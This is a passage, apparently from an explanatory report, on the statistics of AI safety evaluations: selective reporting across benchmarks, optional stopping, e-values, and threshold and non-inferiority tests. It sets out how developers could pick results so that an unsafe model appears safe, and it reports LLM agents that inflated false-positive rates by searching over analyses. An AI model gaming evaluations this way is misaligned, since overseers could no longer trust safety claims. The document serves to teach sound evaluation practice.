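- If the standard error leaves it out, as Messing found that naive standard errors do, each test alone has a rate of 7%, and the best of ten has a rate of 43%.

A shared training run works the same way if the developer's claim is about a training method. Two runs of one method produce somewhat different models, and a lucky run may do well on every benchmark. If the claim is only about the model from that run, the good performance is a real property of the model, and the luck adds no error.

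### How far the best result overstates the improvement

Choosing the highest result also tends to overstate the improvement, an effect known as the winner's curse. Even if each benchmark gives an unbiased estimate of the improvement, the highest of the ten estimates is likely to be high partly because of luck.

When the true improvement is the same on every benchmark and the estimates are independent and equally precise, the average bias is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables, multiplied by the standard error. In the example, where the standard error of a difference is 1.90 percentage points, the bias is as follows:

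| Number of benchmarks | Bias in standard errors | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.5 |

When two equally safe models are compared on ten benchmarks, the best result is an apparent improvement of 2.9 points on average, just short of the 3.1 points needed for significance. The usual 95% confidence interval around that best result contains the true difference only about 78% of the time, and when it misses, it nearly always overstates the improvement.

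If the errors in every pair of benchmark results have the same correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.5 the best of ten results is on average 1.09 standard errors too high. The bias is also smaller if the true improvements differ widely, because a benchmark with a far larger true improvement than the others will nearly always show the largest measured improvement, even without favorable noise.

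### Simulations of selective reporting

Much of the modern concern about this practice comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how far flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data can raise the false-positive rate. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recall that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They write that everyone knew this was wrong but thought of it as something like jaywalking, until simulations showed it was "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank". They later named the practice p-hacking.

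Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, repeated the 2011 simulations and got matching results. They simulated 15,000 studies for each situation, with no true effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted a false positive if any of the available tests was significant at the two-sided 5% level. They then repeated the simulations with ten times as many observations.

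| What the researcher could choose | Tests | 20 per condition | 200 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 3 | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| With or without a covariate, or its interaction with the treatment | 4 | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| All three conditions, or any two of them | 4 | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| All of the above, with the option of adding 50% more data | 96 | 60.8% | 60.1% |

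A covariate is an extra variable, such as the participant's sex, that the analysis adjusts for. In the last row, the researcher can combine the choices, which gives 48 tests on the original data and 48 more after adding observations.

These rates are all lower than they would be for independent tests, because the tests share most of their data. Three independent tests would give 14.3% instead of 9.5%, and 96 would give more than 99%. About 18 independent tests would give a rate of 60.8%. The number of analyses a researcher tried can therefore be a poor guide to how much the false positive rate is inflated, unless the overlap between them is also known.

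Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated 12 forms of p-hacking in *Big little lies*, mostly using samples of 30 to 300, again with no true effect and a 5% level. In the simulation closest to the ten benchmarks, a researcher measures 3, 5 or 10 outcomes in two groups and reports a significant one if any exists. The correlation between outcomes was 0, 0.3 or 0.8. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate was roughly 40%, and it was lower with higher correlations or fewer outcomes. For two-sided tests like theirs, the one-factor formula gives a rate for ten outcomes of about 35% at a correlation of 0.3 and about 17% at 0.8.

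Another of their simulations kept the data fixed and changed only the test. The researcher could choose among seven tests: Student's t test, Welch's test, the Wilcoxon test (equivalent to the Mann-Whitney U test) and four versions of Yuen's test, which discards some of the most extreme values. The false-positive rate was only about 7.5%, roughly what one and a half independent tests would give. The simulated populations were normally distributed with equal variances, and Stefan and Schönbrodt expect larger effects with non-normal data or more complex models.

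Other choices fell in between:

- Splitting the sample by one two-way grouping, such as younger and older participants, and testing each half as well as the whole gave slightly more than 10%.
- Trying logarithmic, reciprocal and square-root transformations of the variables gave more than 25%.
- Trying 12 methods of removing outliers gave almost 30%.
- Comparing several treatment groups with a single control group gave lower rates than choosing among outcomes, because every comparison reuses the control group's data. With groups of equal size this sharing produces a correlation of 0.5. Several versions of a model compared with one predecessor are in a similar position.

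Stefan and Schönbrodt conclude that the inflation of the false positive rate depends mainly on the number of tests and how similar their datasets are. An AI developer who tries another statistical test on the same benchmark results therefore inflates the rate much less than one who switches to a different benchmark.

### Why larger samples do not help

Wegener and colleagues found in simulations that using ten times as much data barely changed the false-positive rates. Stefan and Schönbrodt also found that larger samples rarely protect against p-hacking, although larger samples helped slightly against a few p-hacking methods, such as transforming variables.

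Wegener and colleagues explain this by saying that sampling error does not produce these false positives, which is misleading because a false positive in these simulations is just sampling error that passed the threshold. A larger sample makes the error smaller, but it lowers the threshold by the same proportion. Each test therefore still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the best of ten independent tests still has a 40.1% chance.

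A larger sample reduces the exaggeration. With 5,000 prompts per benchmark instead of 500, the standard error in the example falls from 1.90 to 0.60 points, and the bias in the best of ten falls from 2.9 to 0.9 points. The developer would announce a false improvement just as often, but it would be smaller, and readers who see its size as well as the p-value may judge it too small to matter. Stefan and Schönbrodt found the same reduction in their simulations, but warn that researchers may overinterpret even a tiny effect if it is significant.

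New data help much more if the researcher uses them to repeat the same test. Wegener and colleagues simulated pairs of studies and counted a false positive only when the same analysis was significant in the same direction in both. For the most flexible researcher, the false-positive rate fell from 60.8% to 5.7%. In the benchmark example, a developer could rerun the winning benchmark with 500 fresh prompts. If the models are equally safe, the rerun will show a false improvement 5% of the time, so the chance of finding one in both rounds is 40.1% × 5%, or 2%.

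### When some of the improvements are real

Reporting the best of several tests also makes it easier to detect a real improvement. A single benchmark detects a fall in harmful answers from 10% to 7% about 47% of the time, but if the rate falls that far on all ten benchmarks, at least one detects it 99.8% of the time.

Ulrich and Miller argue that this gain in power offsets much of the damage. They examined how often significant results would replicate after up to eight attempts at p-hacking. The base rate (the share of tested effects that are real) usually affected the replication rate more than p-hacking did. P-hacking did the most harm when real effects were rare and the original studies had high power.

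The same reasoning applies to the benchmark example. Suppose some new models have a true rate of 7% on all ten benchmarks and the rest are no safer than their predecessors. The table shows what share of announced improvements would be false.

| Share of new models that are truly safer | One benchmark named in advance | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 29% |
| 10% | 49% | 78% |

Here too, the base rate matters more than the selection, but selection still roughly triples the share of false announcements when half of the new models are safer. When only a tenth are safer, most announcements based on the best of ten tests are false. Ulrich and Miller say that researchers should always avoid p-hacking because it raises the type 1 error rate.

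### Rubin's objection

Some statisticians and philosophers dispute that selection inflates the error rate. Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that the relevant rate depends on what the researcher claims. If a researcher will reject a hypothesis when any of three tests is significant, the error rate for that decision is 14.3%. But if the claim is about only one hypothesis and depends only on its own test, the rate is 5%, no matter how many other tests the researcher ran. Rubin gives the example of testing for a gender difference in liking ice cream in several European countries and reporting only the result for France. Reporting only that result may bias claims about Europe, but in Rubin's view it does not bias claims about France.

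Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, also calls it a fallacy to apply the error rate of a whole set of hypotheses to one member of the set. If 20 athletes take a drug test and officials announce the one positive result, searching through 20 results does not make that athlete's test less accurate.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the opposite view. As Rubin (2025) describes it in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, she distinguishes a "computed" error rate, based on the reported tests, from an "actual" rate that also counts the unreported ones. If one test out of three is significant and only that one is reported, the computed rate is 5% and the actual rate is 14%. Mayo reasons that a search through many tests often turns up an impressive result by chance alone, so finding one does little to rule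 chance out.

Both sides have their arithmetic right. If the two models are again equally safe, the test on the third of the ten benchmarks gives a false positive in 5% of all datasets, as Rubin says, whether or not the other nine tests are run. But a developer who publishes only the best result will publish this benchmark in a tenth of all datasets, and in 40% of those its result will be a false positive. The 5% rate applies to someone who always sees this benchmark's result, while the 40% rate applies to readers of published results, who see it only when it has beaten the other nine.

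Rubin's distinction is still useful because it shows that the answer depends on how the claim is worded. "The new model gave fewer harmful answers on benchmark 3" is about one named test, whereas any of the ten benchmarks could have supported "The new model is safer". If the developer would have published the broader claim on the strength of whichever benchmark passed, the error rate is 40.1% by Rubin's own account. Safety claims are usually this broad, because benchmarks matter mainly as evidence about behaviour beyond their own prompts. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer", for example, does not refer to a particular test, although that does not reveal whether anyone selected the evidence for it.

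Other cases are less clear. In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061, then removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. Rubin treats these as tests of two different statistical hypotheses, each with its own 5% false positive rate. But the researcher draws the same conclusion about the two groups from either test, and few readers would care about a hypothesis that applies only after one outlier is removed, so the claim that matters had two chances to reach significance. Rubin puts the combined false positive rate at up to 9.8%, which is the rate for two independent tests. These two share nearly all their data, so the true rate is probably much closer to 5%.

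Rubin also discusses a researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean, finds that only the green ones are linked to acne, and announces that jelly beans cause acne. Rubin accepts that hiding the other 19 results can bias this broader conclusion, but only if they are relevant to it and count as evidence that there is no effect. If the tests had too little power to detect an effect, their null results are not evidence for or against one. Rubin allows the researcher to leave the word "green" out of the reported statistical result, and holds that the error rate is still 5%. Because that rate stays the same whether or not the report mentions the colour, readers can learn little from it about how often such announcements are wrong.

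The ten benchmarks meet both of Rubin's conditions because they all test whether the new model is safer and together they have plenty of statistical power. If the new model's true rate of harmful answers were 7% on every benchmark, the chance that nine or more of the ten would fail to show an improvement would be less than 2%. One success and nine failures are therefore strong evidence against a general improvement of that size, and a developer who publishes only the success withholds that evidence.

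Limiting the claim to one benchmark does not remove the winner's curse either. Rubin's argument is about error rates, and the published improvement on the winning benchmark is still 2.9 points too high on average.

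## Running tests in turn until one passes

A developer who runs the ten benchmarks in turn and publishes the first significant improvement has the same 40.1% false-positive rate as one who runs all ten and publishes the best result.

### Stopping at the first pass

A developer who runs tests in turn until one is significant has the same false-positive rate as a developer who runs the whole set and reports any significant result. Both will find a significant result if at least one test in the set would give one, and neither will otherwise. They therefore announce an improvement on exactly the same datasets, whether or not the tests are correlated.

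Stefan and Schönbrodt make the same argument about p-hacking and add that the choice between the two methods affects only which p-value the researcher publishes.

Stopping early saves some work. If the two models are equally safe, the developer runs eight of the ten benchmarks on average. Stopping early also makes the report look cleaner, because a false announcement can follow only a few tests. One in eight comes from the first benchmark, and about 35% come after three tests or fewer.

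Readers can't fix this by correcting for the number of tests the developer discloses. Say a reader divides 5% by that number and accepts only p-values below the result. If the developer has ten comparisons to try, none with a real difference in safety, this reader will still accept a false claim 13% of the time, because the disclosed number leaves out the tests the developer had not yet run.

### Testing in a fixed order

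The reverse rule, running tests in turn until one fails, needs no correction if the developer sets the order of the benchmarks before seeing any results. The developer tests each benchmark at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and can't claim an improvement on that benchmark or any later one. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) describes this as a fixed sequence test, which controls the familywise error rate.

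Let H be the first true null hypothesis in the list. Every other true null hypothesis comes after H, and the developer can test those only after rejecting H. Any false positive therefore requires a false rejection of H, which has a probability of at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends this reasoning to many step-by-step procedures. Such a procedure controls the error rate overall if it controls the rate at the point where the tester has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one, provided that having rejected fewer hypotheses never makes a false rejection more likely.

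Both rules can use the same tests at the same level, but one moves to the next test after a failure and the other after a pass. Continuing after a failure gives the developer another chance at a first false positive. If the developer continues after a pass, that pass was either a real improvement or a false positive that the 5% error rate already covers.

Testing in a fixed order reduces power. Guidance on clinical trials from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of a study whose first test has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has a p-value of 0.001. The second result doesn't count as significant because the first test failed. Ignoring the first result would bring back the inflated error rate.

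In the benchmark example, suppose the new model's true rate of harmful answers is 7% on every benchmark, compared with 10% for the old one. The first test then fails more than half the time, and the developer can't claim any improvement. On average, the developer establishes an improvement on only 0.9 of the ten benchmarks. If the true rate is 5%, the average rises to about five benchmarks. The order of the tests matters a great deal, and the FDA warns that testers often can't determine the best order in advance.

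### Repeated looks at growing data

Instead of moving to another benchmark, a tester can add data to the first one and test again. Statisticians call this optional stopping if the tester stops once the result is significant. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe tabulated its error rates in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives rates for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, along with the stricter level per look that brings the overall rate back to 5%:

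| Number of looks | Overall rate with a 5% test at each look | Level per look for an overall rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson likewise found a false positive rate of nearly 20% for ten looks at the data.

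These rates are lower than for the same number of independent tests (22.6% for five) because each look reuses all the earlier data. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger. It is 0.71 both for looks at 500 and 1,000 prompts and for looks at 5,000 and 10,000, so starting with a larger sample gives no protection if the tester is willing to double it.

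The false positive rate keeps rising with more looks, but more and more slowly. Pocock gives 37% for 100 looks and 53% for 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain.

False-positive rates are somewhat lower for yes-or-no results, which safety evaluations often produce. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated one of the 1969 tables, testing after every toss whether a fair coin was biased. The false-positive rate was about 17% by 50 tosses and 23% by 100, compared with Pocock's 32% and 37% for normal data. One reason is that a two-sided 5% test can't reject fairness before the sixth toss, even if every toss comes up heads.

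Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated optional stopping in a comparison of two groups. In one set of simulations, the researcher first tested with five observations per group, then retested after adding every 1, 5, 10 or 50 more, up to a maximum that ranged from 30 to 300. In another, the maximum stayed at 300 and the starting size varied from 5 to 100. The false-positive rate rose with a higher maximum, a smaller starting sample and smaller batches. It was especially high when the researcher tested after every added observation, even if the maximum was small or the starting sample was large, so a journal can't prevent the problem by requiring a minimum sample size.

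### After an unwelcome answer

After a disappointing result, an evaluator can add prompts, rerun the evaluation or try a different one. The table compares these choices for a developer whose new model is no safer than the old one and who runs one-sided 5% tests until one passes.

| What the developer does after each failed test | Up to two attempts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an equal batch of prompts and tests all the data together | 8.0% | 17% |
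| Reruns the same prompts and tests only the new answers | 8.8% | 24.7% |
| Moves to an unrelated benchmark | 9.8% | 40.1% |

The row for reruns assumes that half of the variance in a result comes from which prompts are in the benchmark and half from how the models happen to answer. Only the answers change in a rerun, so the results have a correlation of 0.5. If the models answered almost identically each time, a rerun would add hardly anything to the chance of a false positive. Rechecking the grading only after a bad score also adds fairly little to that chance if most of the grades stay the same.

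AI systems that analyse data can search in the same way. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had 11 language models analyse simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to look for a better way of adjusting the estimate, and saw the p-value after each attempt. When the models used the complete data in every round, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model.

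The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9% when each model had to fix its method for a round before seeing that round's data. This was about the same as the rate for each model's first attempt, before any search. The models could still learn from earlier rounds, but they could no longer choose a method because it suited the current round's data. When the experimenters reapplied these methods to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

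### Dividing the error rate among planned looks

A tester who wants to look at the data several times can plan the looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. With five looks, Pocock's level is 1.58%. This is less strict than the 1% from dividing 5% by five, because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the organisers had planned five looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single planned analysis. But it was above the 1.58% level required with five looks, and Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

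The stricter levels reduce power unless the tester collects more data. To keep 80% power with five looks, Pocock's method needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a single test. If the difference is real, though, the tester will often stop well before the maximum. A design by O'Brien and Fleming uses very strict levels at first and a final level close to 5%. Its maximum sample is about 3% larger than a single test's, but it rarely allows a very early stop.

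The tester must choose the number of looks beforehand. If five looks fail and the tester then adds a sixth, the overall false positive rate is no longer 5%. Many testers in Pocock's day had made no such plan. In a survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 investigators had analysed the results while the trial was still running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### E-values

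An e-value lets a tester look at the data at any time without planning the looks. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines it as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value can reach 20 in at most 5% of datasets when the null hypothesis is true, because otherwise those datasets alone would push the average above 1. In general, by Markov's inequality,

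P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

The product of independent e-values is also an e-value, so the tester can multiply the results from successive batches of data into a running total, Eₜ. If the null hypothesis is true, the running total satisfies a stronger condition, known as Ville's inequality:

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

In the proof, Eₜ is the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that is fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the gambler will quit on reaching $20. No rule for quitting can make such a game profitable on average, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most $1. It would be more than $1 if the chance of ever reaching $20 were above 5%, so that chance is at most 5%, however often the gambler checks.

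The tester can turn the two-model comparison into a game of this kind. Both models answer random prompts, and the tester bets only on prompts where exactly one of them gives a harmful answer. If the new model is no safer, the old model gives the harmful answer in at most half of these cases. The tester starts with $1 and each time stakes 40% of their current wealth on the old model having given the harmful answer. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If the models are equally safe, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the game is fair.

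The wealth after some possible results is as follows:

| Wins | Losses | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | $20.66 |
| 15 | 4 | $20.16 |
| 15 | 5 | $12.10 |
| 10 | 10 | $0.17 |

The tester can declare the new model safer on reaching $20, which takes at least nine bets. A tester who has 15 wins and five losses, and hasn't reached $20 at any point, can't yet do so, although an ordinary test planned for exactly 20 bets would give a p-value of 0.02. The betting test requires stronger evidence here because it lets the tester stop at any time.

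Suppose the old model really does give the harmful answer in 70% of these cases, as it would if the two models' harmful answers were unrelated and their true rates were 10% and about 4.5%. A single test planned for 40 bets detects the difference about 81% of the time, while the betting method detects it within 40 bets only 67% of the time. However, the betting method finishes within 19 bets in 31% of runs and within 30 in about half, and a tester who has not reached $20 after 40 bets can continue.

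A stake of 40% makes the wealth grow fastest when the true share is 70%. A poorly chosen stake slows the growth, but the 5% guarantee still holds as long as the tester sets the stake before seeing the next result.

A tester using e-values can also change benchmarks partway through, but must carry over the wealth from the old benchmark, including any losses. If a first benchmark leaves $0.50 and a second multiplies it by 30, the tester has $15 and can't claim a significant result. A tester who hid the first benchmark would report $30. The guarantee therefore depends on counting every bet. The combined test supports only the claim that the new model is safer on at least one of the benchmarks.

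### Sequential methods in language-model evaluation

Researchers applied these methods to language models in several 2026 papers, mainly to reduce computing costs. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's approach on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping once the uncertainty in a model's score fell to ±2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80%. They describe the loss of power from repeated looks as modest. They compared many pairs of models without correcting for the number of pairs, so the error rate for a whole ranking could still be high.

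Shortening an evaluation saves less when the models being compared are similar. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortening methods, notes that telling two similar models apart may take almost the full benchmark.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct a confidence sequence for a single model's score. This is a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true score at every point in the evaluation. An ordinary confidence interval has that chance only at a sample size chosen beforehand. Their method tests every possible score with its own e-value and keeps the scores whose wealth has stayed below $20. They also tried choosing the most informative questions, but picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

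Operators of public leaderboards also test repeatedly, because they rerun benchmarks and update the rankings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, simulated ten models over repeated runs of a 100-question benchmark. Ordinary t tests, even when corrected for the number of model pairs, produced false rankings at a rate well above the 5% target when the researchers counted errors across all the runs. An e-value method kept the rate within the target. In one simulation where the models had different strengths on different questions, this method needed 56 full runs to detect 90% of the true differences, while a similar method that did not adapt to the amount of noise needed 95.

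On a real benchmark of mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues' method settled 41 of 45 comparisons after two runs, but three closely matched models remained unranked after 20 runs. They also found that betting question by question, as in the example above, can produce false rankings on a fixed benchmark. This happened when each model was better on different questions, or when several answers came from the same conversation. Betting this way requires prompts drawn independently from a wider population.

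*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to audits in which the auditor keeps changing direction. The auditor looks for a type of input on which a system performs below a set standard, and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The null hypothesis is that the system meets the standard on every sufficiently common type of input, so the auditor is testing the same claim even after moving to a new topic. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 observations, while one who had to search for it needed more.

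Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite conclusion, that the auditor's search will not find a failure. For this, the auditor must set a minimum number of observations in advance. They prove that until the auditor reaches that minimum, no test that remains valid whenever the auditor stops can have more power than its false-positive rate. If that rate is 5%, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring an early pass.

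The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that decides when to stop an evaluation based on the precision of the score, not on whether the result is favourable. It stops once a Bayesian interval around the score is narrow enough, or once more data would barely narrow it (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine trials on benchmarks of about 200 questions, each repeated ten times, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the scores by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. This removes the most direct way of stopping on a lucky result, but the tool does not cap the type 1 error rate.

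This approach has trouble especially with rare successes. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and its score of zero will look precise. To delay stopping in such cases, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials involved a success rate that low, but Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

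## Which error grows when the claim is that a model is safe

In the ten-benchmark example, the developer hopes for a significant result, because it would mean that the new model is safer. In many tests for dangerous capabilities, the null hypothesis is that the model adds no danger, and the developer hopes not to reject it. Which error selection makes more likely therefore depends on the null hypothesis:

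| Null hypothesis | Result the developer wants | Error that makes a dangerous model look safe |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is no safer than the old one | Significant | Type 1 |
| The model adds no danger | Not significant | Type 2 |
| The model's capability is at or above the threshold | Significant | Type 1 |

### Hoping for a non-significant result

Suppose a developer tests whether a model helps people carry out a harmful task, with the null hypothesis that it doesn't. A false positive then means concluding that the model helps when it doesn't, and a type 2 error means failing to detect that it helps when it does.

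Suppose the developer runs five independent tests, each with 80% power to detect a real danger, and publishes only the one that shows the least danger. A single test misses the danger 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. False alarms almost disappear, because a harmless model would have to fail all five tests by chance. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a miss falls to about 49%.

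A larger sample makes a missed danger less likely, although it does not lower the type 1 error rate of the best of several tests. Doubling the data in each test raises its power from 80% to about 97%, which lowers the chance that at least one of the five misses the danger from 67% to about 14%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of harmful uplift (how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm) should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, because a missed danger does more harm. They recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. At 95% power, a developer who runs five independent tests and publishes only the one showing the least evidence of danger will still miss a real danger of that size 23% of the time.

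Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. With five tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers each test's significance level from 5% to 1%, which reduces the power of a test that had 80% power to about 56%. A correction that guards against false claims of improvement therefore also makes a developer more likely to miss a real danger. They advise reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

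Researchers in other fields seem to prefer non-significant results when significance is inconvenient. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, looked at behavioural ecology, where experimenters often assign animals to groups at random and then check whether the groups differ in some other way, such as body size. A significant difference is unwelcome because it casts doubt on the experiment, but chance alone should produce one in 5% of such checks. Of 250 articles that reported these checks, only four (1.6%) contained a significant difference, when chance should have produced at least 12 or 13 (p = 0.005). The true shortfall is probably larger, because the 250 articles reported 510 checks in total.

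Researchers may have left out the missing results, or they may have adjusted the data or the analysis until the difference was no longer significant. Chuard and colleagues call the second practice reverse p-hacking. They expected it to leave a cluster of p-values just above 0.05 and found none, although they concluded afterwards that it need not leave one. They consider omission the simpler explanation. Their study can't show how often AI developers do either.

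### Testing whether a capability is below a threshold

When a safety evaluation tests whether danger can be ruled out, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so a type 1 error means concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of task, and the developer tests it on 100 of them. For a model exactly at the threshold, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or 4 percentage points. To pass a one-sided 5% test, the model must score at most 20 − 1.645 × 4 = 13.4%, which means 13 successes or fewer. A score of 15% is below the threshold but doesn't pass, because a model with a true rate of 20% would often score that low.

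A model exactly at the threshold passes this test about 5% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests on unrelated sets of tasks and reports only the best result, the model passes about 23% of the time. The table gives exact figures for a model with the same true success rate on all five sets. They are slightly lower than these at the threshold because successes come in whole numbers.

| True success rate | Passes one test named in advance | Passes at least one of five | Passes all five |
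|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | 52% |
| 15% | 35% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 20% (dangerous) | 4.7% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 25% (dangerous) | 0.2% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |

Selection most increases the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model when the model's true rate is close to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 25% rarely passes even with five attempts.

A developer can get the same effect by moving the threshold. A model with 17 successes fails the test for a 20% threshold but would pass one for 25%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to common pitfalls in evaluation work, recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation instead of debating them once it is under way.

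Finding no errors in a test does not show that the error rate is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check on an AI evaluation method in which none of 20 components produced a false signal. If the true rate of false signals were 13.9%, this result would still occur 5% of the time, so 13.9% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The check passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance set in advance.

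Ruling out a rarer harm takes more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% if the harm rate to be ruled out is 1%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that. For a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts, and a model with that rate would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

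These figures assume that the developer ran only one set of prompts. A developer who ran five separate sets of 299 prompts on a model with a 1% harm rate would get at least one set with no harmful responses about 22% of the time, and could publish that set as evidence that the model is safe.

### Requiring every test to pass

The last column of the earlier table shows the opposite rule, under which the developer makes the claim only if all the tests pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed that it needs no correction for the number of tests.

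Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

If the fabric is unacceptable, it does not meet at least one standard, say fire resistance. The buyer can then accept it only if the fire test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests too can only lower the probability of wrongly accepting it, whether or not the tests are independent.

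The chance of wrongly accepting a fabric is highest, at 5%, when the fabric just misses one standard and easily meets all the others, because acceptance then depends on one test. A fabric that fails several standards is less likely to be accepted.

However, the rule reduces power. If each of ten independent tests would pass a safe model 80% of the time, it passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. To restore the overall figure to 80%, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 2.2 times as much data per test. As Berger notes, the statistician E. L. Lehmann proved in 1952 that, under certain conditions, no other rule with the same error rate accepts good products more often. This result compares only rules under which a better result can never turn a pass into a fail.

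The 5% guarantee also depends on keeping every test. A model that is exactly at the danger threshold for one capability and far below it for nine others passes all ten tests about 5% of the time. If the developer may drop one failed test as uninformative, the model nearly always passes.

### Showing that a new model is no worse

Developers often compare a model with a predecessor already on the market, and may report no significant increase in harmful behaviour. This finding is weak evidence if the test used few prompts. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the new one 15%. A one-sided test at the 5% level misses the increase about 23% of the time with 500 prompts per model, and about 72% of the time with 100. A developer who wants a non-significant result therefore benefits from collecting less data.

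A non-inferiority test removes this advantage. The developer chooses a margin, the smallest increase that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least that much, and the developer can reject it only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below the margin.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the old model gives harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts and the new model to 11%. The increase is about half a standard error, far from significant, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 4.2 points, so the new model fails the non-inferiority test. With 500 prompts, a new model that is as safe as the old one would pass only about 47% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,240 prompts.

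An equivalence test also checks the other direction. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes the standard version, "two one-sided tests" (TOST). One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other whether it is above the lower margin. Both have to succeed, so each can use the full 5% level, for the reason Berger gave. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend TOST in place of claims of "no significant difference". For safety, the upper margin is usually the one that matters.

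The same reasoning applies to comparisons with several predecessors. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021), a paper on clinical trials, runs several non-inferiority tests without correction and requires all of them to succeed. A developer might instead claim that a model is no worse on any benchmark and better on at least one. The developer has several chances to meet the second condition, so that part needs a correction for multiple testing. For the combined claim, *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (2023) derives a significance level that depends on the number of outcomes, their correlations, the sample sizes and the margins.

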